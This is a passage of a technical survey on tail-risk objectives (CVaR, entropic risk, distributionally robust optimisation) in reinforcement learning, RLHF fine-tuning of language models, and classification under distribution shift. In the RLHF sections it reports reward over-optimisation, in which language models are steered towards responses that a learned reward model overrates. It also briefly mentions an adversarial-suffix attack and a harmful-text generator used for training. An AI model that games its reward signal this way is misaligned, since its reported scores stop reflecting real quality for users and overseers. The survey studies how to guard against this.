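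Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad decisions. It starts with $\alpha=1$ and lowers $\alpha$ to the target over the first 80% of training, so the policy learns from successful runs early on. A sampler also makes difficult conditions, such as expensive guards, more common. Both parts were necessary in the maze. When $\alpha$ was lowered gradually without the sampler, the policy took the short path, and with the sampler alone it failed to learn from successful runs. In a driving task at $\alpha=0.01$, where a car follows an erratic leader, CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the other methods and avoided the rare accidents of the risk-neutral policy. The standard CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR there than the risk-neutral policy. CeSoR works only if the trainer can control some of the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator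 and often impossible elsewhere.

### Learning from every run

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) needs no such control. It keeps every run, caps each return at $C$ and maximises the mean of the capped returns. By the identity given earlier, this is equivalent to maximising CVaR if $C$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the optimal policy's returns. Successful runs now count as better than failures, but any return above $C$ counts the same as $C$. Because the right cap is unknown, the algorithm moves $C$ towards the $\alpha$-quantile of the current policy's returns after each update and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum.

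They compared return capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO to the worst runs only. In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, all six return-capping runs found the long path. Two of the six CVaR-PPO runs found it, one took the short path and three never reached the target. The standard gradient failed in all six runs. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the standard gradient learned to bet almost nothing, which is safe but far from optimal even for CVaR. In a road-navigation task, return capping was hardly better than CVaR-PPO, except that two of eight CVaR-PPO runs failed to reach the goal.

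The method's weak point is the choice of minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked worst, because the policy found the short path early and stayed on it. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, a minimum based on a very cautious policy did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to train a risk-neutral policy first, which took 400,000 simulation steps.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the return can be optimised step by step, because the quantile at one state follows from the reward and the quantiles at the next state. A value network can therefore learn from every run. Their algorithm mixes the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for these quantiles. Both terms target the same quantity, so the mixture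 doesn't change the objective, and the trainer can reduce the quantile term to zero during training.

With only 20 runs per update and ten random seeds, their method found the long path in a maze quickly and reliably at $\alpha=0.1$. Return capping earned high returns there but did not always settle on the long path. In Lunar Lander, where landing on the right added random noise to the reward, only the new method landed on the left almost every time. The maze is the better evidence because it contains a trade-off between average return and risk. In Lunar Lander the noise averages zero, so landing on the left does not lower the average return. Mead and colleagues had already added 70 points for landing on the right to create a trade-off. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge to the optimal policy from an arbitrary start.

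Moghimi and Ku change the objective instead. They use distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of the return at each state, not just its mean. This lets them optimise any spectral measure, including a mixture of the mean and CVaR. Their algorithm builds a concave utility from the quantiles of the current return distribution, then finds the best policy for that utility, with the running total of rewards and the accumulated discount included in the state. It then rebuilds the utility from the new policy's returns and repeats. The objective value never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop before reaching the best policy.

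In the trading task the objective did what it was supposed to do. Training on CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ instead of the mean raised that CVaR from −1.36 to −0.21 and lowered the mean from 1.43 to 0.56. The windy version of Lunar Lander was less orderly. The table gives averages over random seeds, with standard deviations:

| Training objective | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
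| Mean, standard distributional method | 32.7 ± 9.0 | 3.8 ± 13.7 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Mean, Moghimi and Ku's method | 27.4 ± 12.9 | 10.2 ± 14.1 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 22.3 ± 12.7 | 3.4 ± 13.1 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 31.7 ± 11.2 | 14.2 ± 13.5 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

Training on the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ gave a worse CVaR at that level than training on the mixture, or even on the mean with the same algorithm. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to blindness to success. The mixture beat pure CVaR by 10.7 points, but with five seeds the standard error of that difference is about 11, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

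### One decision, learned from logged data

Often nobody can run a new policy to see what happens. A hospital may have only records of past patients, the treatments they received and the results. If the records also give the probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ with which the old policy chose treatment $a$ for a patient with features $x$, the trainer can estimate the CVaR of a new policy $\pi$ by reweighting:

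$$\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\max(0,b-r_i)\Big\}$$

The reweighting increases the amount of data needed. If the old policy gave a treatment to 10% of 1,000 patients, only 100 records are relevant to evaluating a policy that gives it to everyone, and at $\alpha=0.1$ only about ten of those are in the tail. A worst-case criterion with a KL ball also reweights the records, with an extra factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse. It guards against a future in which bad outcomes are more frequent, but it does not correct for doctors having chosen treatments for reasons missing from the records, unless the resulting error is within the ball.

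A single decision cannot be inconsistent over time, but a problem like the one in the two-step example arises when the patient's condition takes the place of the first step. Suppose that half the patients have a health score of 0 and half a score of 3, and that a safe treatment adds 1 while a risky one adds 4 or −1 with equal probability. Maximising CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ over all patients means giving the risky treatment to the sicker half and the safe one to the healthier half. Maximising it for each patient separately means giving everyone the safe treatment. A health service concerned with the average outcome of its worst-off patients would use the first calculation, and a patient afraid of getting worse would prefer the second.

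## Language models: the worst responses and the uncertain reward

A language model is a policy too. Its actions are tokens (words or parts of words), its starting state is the prompt, and it normally collects a single reward at the end of a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward comes from a model of human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ on prompt $x$ with probability

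$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Training then raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference model, which keeps the text fluent.

The average reward can hide harmful responses. A model that scores −100 on one response in a thousand and 1 on the rest averages 0.899, which is higher than a model that scores 0.85 every time. Some safety methods also cap the expected harmfulness, but Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that good responses can still offset bad ones under such a cap.

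### Training on the worst part of a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse RLHF, applies CVaR to the returns. In each training iteration, the trainer draws 128 prompts, generates one response to each, computes the 128 returns and updates the model with PPO on only the lowest ones, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In one task of 194 iterations, it kept all 128 for the first 30 iterations, then steadily fewer, and 52 from iteration 185 onwards, a tail fraction of 0.4. This schedule follows CeSoR, for the same reason that a policy trained only on failures learns nothing from successes. Training also starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

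The trainer therefore used the full tail fraction only in the last ten iterations, and it kept about 73% of the responses over the whole run. The update also differs from the CVaR gradient derived in the previous section, which subtracts the quantile and so only makes actions in bad runs less likely. Here PPO rescales its estimates of how well each token choice did so that they average zero over the selected responses, which makes some of the choices in those responses more likely.

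The tests used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In the film-review task, the model continues the opening of a review and a classifier rewards positive sentiment. In the other two tasks, it continues Wikipedia discussion comments or web text and a classifier rewards non-toxic writing. The table gives the average score on the prompts whose own text scored worst. Higher is better.

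| Task | Model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training seeds. The gain is about two standard errors on film reviews and about ten on Wikipedia comments. The GPT-J figures come from one seed.

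The average over all prompts rose too, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on film reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text, with one seed each. If ordinary RLHF had fully maximised the average, a tail objective could not have produced a higher one, so ordinary RLHF had probably stopped short of its optimum, or the two methods had moved different distances from the reference model. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed sample of good text. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, the average score rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Part of the benefit may therefore come from optimising the same reward more strongly, which a weaker KL penalty would also do. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence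 would separate this effect from that of the tail objective.

### Bad prompts and bad luck

Risk-Averse RLHF uses one response per prompt in each batch, so the tail depends on both prompts and responses. A low return can come from a hostile prompt or from a bad answer to an ordinary one. The results table covers only the first case, because it groups prompts by how bad they were to begin with.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of −10 on a tenth of the prompts and 5 on the rest. On each prompt, a second model earns −10 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise. Both have an average reward of 3.5, and pooling all prompts gives both a CVaR of −10 at $\alpha=0.1$. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging gives 3.5 for the first model and −10 for the second. The first model's reward on any given prompt never varies, so its per-prompt CVaR equals the mean and gives no extra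 weight to the prompts where it does badly.

The pooled score can never be higher than the per-prompt score. In the worst-case form of CVaR, an adversary can multiply the probability of any response by up to $1/\alpha$ in both versions, but it can shift probability between prompts only in the pooled version. A developer worried about hostile users would want the pooled tail, while someone worried that an ordinary question occasionally gets a terrible answer would want the per-prompt tail.

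Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the per-prompt tail in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They say that Risk-Averse RLHF has the same objective, although its algorithm ranks a whole batch of different prompts. They compare their method with the original implementation of Risk-Averse RLHF and score both on the per-prompt tail, which somewhat favours their own method.

### One policy for every tail fraction

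Risk-Averse RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants a cautious medical assistant and a freer creative-writing assistant must train two models. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. At each step they draw eight prompts, pick a random $\alpha$ for each, and sample 32 responses per prompt. They use Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula instead of ranking the responses, and a small neural network predicts the threshold $\eta(x,\alpha)$ from the prompt $x$ and the tail fraction $\alpha$.

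The model needs a way to respond to $\alpha$. Stating and explaining the value in the prompt worked worse than changing the model's parameters. The main version keeps the original parameters fixed and adds five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, which control how tokens influence one another. Another network blends the five sets according to $\alpha$. Together, these additions increase the parameter count of Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, by about 1%.

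Liu and colleagues trained at $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between, with 64 responses per prompt and five seeds. These are the results for Pythia-70M on a safety task, where the score is minus a harmfulness rating:

| Policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
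| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate Risk-Averse RLHF policy for each column | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Single risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single policy performs nearly as well as four separate ones, and its behaviour changes with the input $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the average score of its worst fifth of responses from 8.55 to 6.12. These scores come from the model that supplied the training signal, so Liu and colleagues also had another language model judge safety. Across all three tasks, the separately trained policies won 49% to 56% of the judge's comparisons with the single policy.

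An adjustable setting was hardly necessary here, though, because the policy trained only at $\alpha=0.1$ comes within 0.06 of the adjustable one in every column. The reward measures only harm, so a cautious policy loses almost no reward. In a film-review task the gap at $\alpha=0.8$ was larger, 0.79 against 0.90, but smaller than its standard error. A test that also rewarded helpfulness would better show whether users benefit from choosing $\alpha$.

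The reported results for larger models follow the same pattern. On the safety task, the adjustable policy scored from 8.61 to 9.38 with Pythia-2.8B and from 8.68 to 9.44 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, within 0.05 of the separate policies. But the figures for Risk-Averse RLHF are oddly regular. All twenty scores for policies trained at one fixed level are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and eighteen of the twenty are exactly 0.11 higher for Llama than for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on such different models would not normally differ by such constant amounts, so the larger models add little independent evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

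Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$. They also warn that users could raise it to make a model less careful, and recommend restricting $\alpha$ to a tested range in high-stakes uses.

### Searching for rare bad responses

Both methods learn only from responses that the model happens to produce. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, a trainer who samples 128 per step will see it about once in 7,800 steps, yet a service that answers a billion queries will produce a thousand of them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find such failures. Their method, RePULSe, runs ordinary RLHF and adds a step that lowers the probability of responses drawn from

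$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-t\,r(x,y)}$$

which favours responses that score badly but that the current model $\pi$ might still write. The second model learns to imitate $\sigma$, and reweighting its samples corrects for imperfect imitation. It keeps learning as $\pi$ changes.

With the loss defined as minus the reward, $\sigma$ is the worst-case distribution of entropic risk. Differentiating gives

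$$\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-tr}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the average gradient that RePULSe uses to push down bad responses. If the step has weight $c$, the method therefore minimises the mean loss plus $ct$ times the entropic risk for each prompt. It is a tail objective with a better way of finding the tail.

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a single prompt with responses of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of a list of swear words exactly. Ordinary RLHF cut that probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept lowering it and finished with almost the same average reward. They then trained two small chat models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and hostile prompts. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so they gave it half as many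 updates to keep the comparison fair. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low scores, especially where that frequency was already low. An automated attack that optimises ten extra tokens at the end of a prompt also appeared to succeed less often against it.

RePULSe's advantage depended on training nearly to convergence. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, ordinary methods given twice as many updates performed much better. Zhao and colleagues did not compare RePULSe directly with Risk-Averse RLHF, but they regard Risk-Averse RLHF as close to a baseline they did test, which draws its bad responses from the current model. RePULSe also requires training a model to produce harmful text, and that model could do damage if it leaked.

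### When the reward model is wrong

All these methods find bad responses by their scores, so a harmful response that the reward model scores highly never enters the tail, however small $\alpha$ is. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and training steers the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. In 2023 Gao and colleagues trained policies to maximise one reward model's score and checked them with a stronger reward model. The first model's score kept rising, while the stronger model's rose and then fell, an effect called reward over-optimisation.

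A trainer can guard against it by treating the scores as uncertain. Here the uncertainty set contains possible rewards, whereas the sets in earlier sections contained possible mixes of cases. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one prompt, list the scores $\hat r_i$ of its possible responses, and allow any true rewards whose total absolute difference from the scores is at most $\delta$. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$. The worst case takes the whole $\delta$ off the most likely response, so the policy's worst-case value is

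$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response has the best score. Maximising this value therefore tends to spread probability evenly over the top few responses.

Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards. If a reward model rates everything too highly by the same amount, the policy's value is lower than it seems, but no other policy would have done better, so the regret is unaffected. To make response $i$ look like a missed opportunity, the adversary adds $\delta$ to its reward. This raises the policy's own reward by $\delta\pi_i$, so the gap grows by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$, and the worst-case regret is

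$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$:

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best worst-case value | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best worst-case regret | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

If the scores are right, the regret policy earns 2.75 on average and the value policy 2.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy never does worse when the scores rank the responses correctly. But if the true rewards of the top two responses are swapped, the regret policy earns 2.25 and the value policy still earns 2.5. The case for regret therefore depends on the reward model being better at ranking responses than at measuring how good they are. That is plausible, since the model learned from comparisons.

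Listing every possible response is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a bonus added to each response's score. They start from GRPO, a form of RLHF that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the others'. The bonus tends to be largest for responses with a high score and a low probability, which slows the policy's collapse onto a single response. The value of $\delta$ rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the scores become less reliable there.

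They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with five seeds. A separate, larger reward model stood in for human judgement and agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest improvement, as measured by the larger model, and the training reward model's score at the same point.

| Method | Separate model | Training reward model |
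|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, final version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Guarding against the worst-case value was much worse than not guarding at all. Guarding against worst-case regret helped only in the final version, which spreads the bonus over the sampled responses and adjusts $\delta$ during training. The training reward model still overstated the improvement by 1.10 points. Finding the peak also requires a trustworthy judge of when to stop. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the starting $\delta$ and tune other settings.

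### Uncertain and corrupted preferences

The people whose comparisons train a model may differ from the people who use it, so there are several robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start instead from REBEL, an algorithm that takes two responses to the same prompt and uses least squares to fit the difference in how much their log-probabilities change to the difference in their rewards. They minimise the worst-case squared error over KL, chi-square or Wasserstein sets around the training data. With a KL set the method reduces to reweighting the examples, and with a Wasserstein set to a penalty on the gradient.

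They prove that the squared error in the parameters can shrink in proportion to $d/n$, for $d$ features and $n$ examples, whereas earlier analyses of robust DPO gave $\sqrt{d/n}$. A hundred times as much data then cuts the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in the features and that the data cover all the features. In tests with mixtures of preferences absent from training, their method did better than both earlier robust methods and ordinary ones.

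Corrupted feedback needs a different remedy. Mislabelled comparisons tend to have high losses, and a KL set gives high losses more weight, so the wrong labels would influence training the most. The R3M method treats wrong labels as rare outliers and estimates them along with the reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, cited earlier in the discussion of the running total, addresses corrupted feedback and also uses a static CVaR objective.

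Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three kinds of change in a robust version of DPO: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within each group, and in the preference labels. The part for labels has a simple form. Let $m$ be DPO's margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. Ordinary DPO has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If an adversary may flip the label with probability up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss is

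$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(0,m)$$

because flipping a label changes the loss by exactly $m$. Ordinary DPO can always lower the loss by increasing the margin. The robust loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$ and corresponds to 90% confidence in the label. An outright mistake therefore pulls the model less far than it would in ordinary DPO.

Jian and Yang report results better than or comparable to those of ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift. However, their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data from that group.

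### When only the best attempt counts

Risk aversion is the wrong aim when someone can generate several responses, check them and keep the best, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.6, and another gets 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average and the higher CVaR at every $\alpha$. But if we keep the best of eight independent responses, the second model's average reward is $1-0.7^8\approx0.94$, while the first still gets 0.6.

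In general, let $Q(u)$ be the reward at rank $u$, where 0 is the worst response and 1 the best. The expected best of $K$ independent attempts is

$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1}\,Q(u)\,du$$

This is a spectral measure with the weights reversed, so it is risk-seeking. With eight attempts, the worse half of the responses gets only 0.4% of the weight.

The same objective is risk-averse across prompts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in $K$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, whose derivative in $p$ is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. With eight attempts, the derivative is 7.46 at $p=0.01$ and 0.06 at $p=0.5$, so training puts about 120 times as much weight on improving the harder problem.

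Best-of-several training needs a reliable check. If an imperfect reward model chooses among the attempts, each extra attempt is another chance for it to choose a response it overrates, and over-optimisation returns.

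## Robustness: shifted test data versus corrupted training data

In machine learning, "robust" has two meanings that call for opposite treatment of high losses. A model is robust to shift if it still works when the mix of cases changes after training. Tail objectives are meant to achieve this by giving high losses more weight. A model is robust to outliers if a few corrupted training examples, such as photographs with the wrong label, barely affect it. Methods for this second kind of robustness give high losses less weight.

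Model A from the first section has a loss of 1 on nine examples and 11 on the tenth. If the tenth example is a rare but genuine case, a cautious trainer should try to reduce its loss. If its label is wrong, the trainer should ignore it, because fitting it would make the model worse. The ten losses are the same in both situations, so an objective that depends only on the losses has the same value in both.

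*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates the two problems by when they arise. Corruption happens before training and makes the data differ from the population they should represent, while shift happens after training, when the population changes, so one project can easily face both.

### Good performance on unknown subpopulations

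Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the main argument for using the tail against shift. Many datasets mix subpopulations that nobody has labelled, so Duchi and Namkoong minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a divergence $\rho$ of the training distribution. They measure divergence with the family

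$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1$$

where $k=2$ gives half the chi-square divergence and $k$ near 1 gives roughly the KL divergence. A smaller $k$ makes it cheaper to multiply the probability of a rare case, so the uncertainty set is larger. The worst-case loss has a threshold formula like CVaR's:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-\eta)^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},\quad c=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}$$

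CVaR has the same form with $k_*=1$ and $c=1/\alpha$. A larger $k_*$ puts more emphasis on the largest losses. For Model A with $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, the best threshold is $-1$ and the formula gives 5, the same score as the earlier one for the chi-square ball of radius 1.

In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, a model must predict all measurements from two groups with a single number. The first group, 90% of the measurements, scatters around 0, and the second scatters equally widely around 10. The average squared error is lowest at 1, which is a squared distance of 1 from the first centre and 81 from the second. They prove that, as $\alpha$ shrinks to 0, the CVaR solution moves to the point that minimises the largest distance to any centre. Here that point is 5, at a squared distance of 25 from both centres. Training reaches it without knowing which measurement belongs to which group.

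Robust training does not help if the same model is best for every subpopulation. In a linear regression with the right variables and symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true coefficients minimise both the average loss and each of these worst-case losses. With finite data, the robust estimate may be noisier than the one that minimises the average loss.

### The price in data

For losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained model's excess worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

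| $k$ | $k_*$ | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 or less | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |

The slower rates come from rare events that the sample may miss. If a loss of $M$ occurs with probability $p$, the worst-case distribution can raise that probability to about $p^{1/k_*}$, up to constants. An event with probability $1/n$ is absent from about 37% of samples of size $n$, yet it adds about $Mn^{-1/k_*}$ to the worst-case loss. With 10,000 examples, this added loss is $0.01M$ at $k=2$ and $0.16M$ at $k=1.25$. Protecting against shifts that make very rare cases much more common therefore takes far more data, even when losses are bounded.

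### What the experiments found

For their largest set of results, Duchi and Namkoong replaced between 0 and 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones and trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network. They used $k=2$ and $\rho=50$, which gives a set of distributions large enough to contain any subpopulation that makes up 1% of the data. The table gives the percentage of typewritten test digits that were misclassified.

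| Typewritten share in training | ERM, all digits | Robust, all digits | ERM, digit 9 | Robust, digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

The robust model's error rate on handwritten digits was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher than ERM's. When 1% of the training digits were typewritten, its error rate on typewritten digits was 0.83 points lower, so its overall error is lower only if typewritten digits make up more than roughly 11% to 19% of the cases in use. ERM is the better choice for someone who expects that share to stay at 1%. The gains also varied by digit, and with no typewritten digits in training, the robust model did worse than ERM on the digit 6 (38.4% errors against 35.6%).

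In a second test, they predicted violent crime rates from 122 attributes of a community. Over 50 random splits of the data, the robust model's median error was similar to or slightly higher than that of regularised ERM, and its maximum error was much smaller.

The result was different in a third test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, where the robust classifier beat ERM on average as well as on the hardest breed. The right breed was among its top five predictions 17% of the time for the hardest breed, against 3% for ERM, and 38% of the time on average over all breeds, against 28%. A method that gives up average performance to do better on the tail should not improve both. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective was also acting as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

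They have no general rule for choosing $k$ and $\rho$, but they propose two heuristics. A trainer can sort the examples by the value to be predicted, split them into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The trainer can also tune on a small extra dataset from a group known to be difficult. In a simulation, 100 such examples were enough to choose settings that also worked well for a much rarer group.

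*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds for DRO in which a larger set of distributions reduces sensitivity to shift but increases the regularisation penalty. It compares DRO with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as the data move away from the training distribution. Robust satisficing can be the better choice when the direction of the shift is known but its size is very uncertain.

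### Small uncertainty sets and the variance of the loss

DRO can help even when the training and test data come from the same distribution, because the training set is only a sample. A model whose losses vary widely can have a low training loss by luck. Standard results therefore bound a model's population risk by its average training loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)/n}$, so it makes sense to minimise that sum. However, the sum is generally not convex, even when the loss is.

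Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that a small chi-square ball solves this problem. If the ball's radius is $\rho/n$, with the halved divergence, then

$$\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_q[L]=\hat{\mathbb{E}}[L]+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(L)}{n}}$$

provided that no loss lies more than $\sqrt{n/(2\rho)}$ standard deviations below the mean. This is the chi-square identity derived earlier, but with a shrinking radius the condition is much easier to meet. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\rho=3$, it fails only if some loss is about 41 standard deviations below the mean. The left-hand side is always convex when the loss is.

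Suppose again that Model A has a loss of 11 on a tenth of the cases. The variance of its loss is 9, so at $\rho=3$ its score is $2+\sqrt{54/n}$. This is 2.73 with 100 examples, worse than Model B's 2.2, but 2.07 with 10,000 examples, which is better. The ranking switches at 1,350 examples, because the penalty for variable loss shrinks as the number of examples grows.

With a fixed radius, Model A's penalty stays the same however many examples arrive. This suits distribution shift, because more data about today's population don't help predict how far tomorrow's will move. The radius should therefore shrink as $n$ grows when DRO guards against sampling error, but not when it guards against shift.

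Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which the robust method's excess risk shrinks as $\log n/n$, while ERM's shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The advantage requires a good model with low variance. In classical estimation problems where the model has the right form, ERM is already close to optimal, and the robust method adds a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$.

### When the loss is only right or wrong

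One objection to the whole approach comes from classification, where the goal is usually to make few mistakes, meaning a low 0-1 loss. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that ranking classifiers by their worst-case 0-1 loss over any f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate.

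For CVaR the proof takes two lines. Suppose that a classifier has an error rate $e$. If $e\ge\alpha$, the worst $\alpha$ fraction of cases consists entirely of errors and the CVaR is 1. Otherwise it contains all the errors, which make up a fraction $e/\alpha$ of it. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(e/\alpha,\,1)$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of 25%, and 8% becomes 40%, so their order doesn't change. All ordinary rates of 20% or more tie at a worst-case rate of 100%. For a chi-square ball of radius $r$, the worst-case error also rises with $e$, as $e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$, until it reaches 1. In general, the worst-case distribution can only move probability from right answers to wrong ones, so raising the ordinary error never lowers the worst-case error. A trainer who chooses a model or its settings by worst-case error will therefore choose whatever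 has the lowest ordinary error.

Training needs a smoother substitute, or surrogate loss, such as log-loss. Hu and colleagues show that this does not fully solve the problem. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, robust training under the common surrogates still leads to the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution. The earlier forecasting example shows why, since emphasising the tail changed the forecast from 80% and 20% to 61% and 39% but left the same answer more likely.

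With limited data and a limited model, they prove that any solution of the robust problem also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to bad mistakes. For entropic risk, this steeper loss can be worked out exactly. Suppose a binary classifier is trained with the logistic loss $L=\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive when the classifier is right. At $t=1$, entropic risk is the logarithm of the average of $e^{L}=1+e^{-m}$, so minimising it is the same as minimising the average of $e^{-m}$, the exponential loss. At a margin of $-5$, the slope has magnitude 0.99 under the logistic loss and 148 under the exponential loss. A mislabelled example with that margin therefore has about 150 times as much influence under the exponential loss.

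A steeper loss gives a different classifier when the model cannot fit all the data, and that classifier may do better on a minority, as it did on the typewritten digits. But the theory doesn't guarantee fewer errors after a shift, and a worst-case error rate can't show whether the steeper loss reduced them.

### Adding structure to the shift

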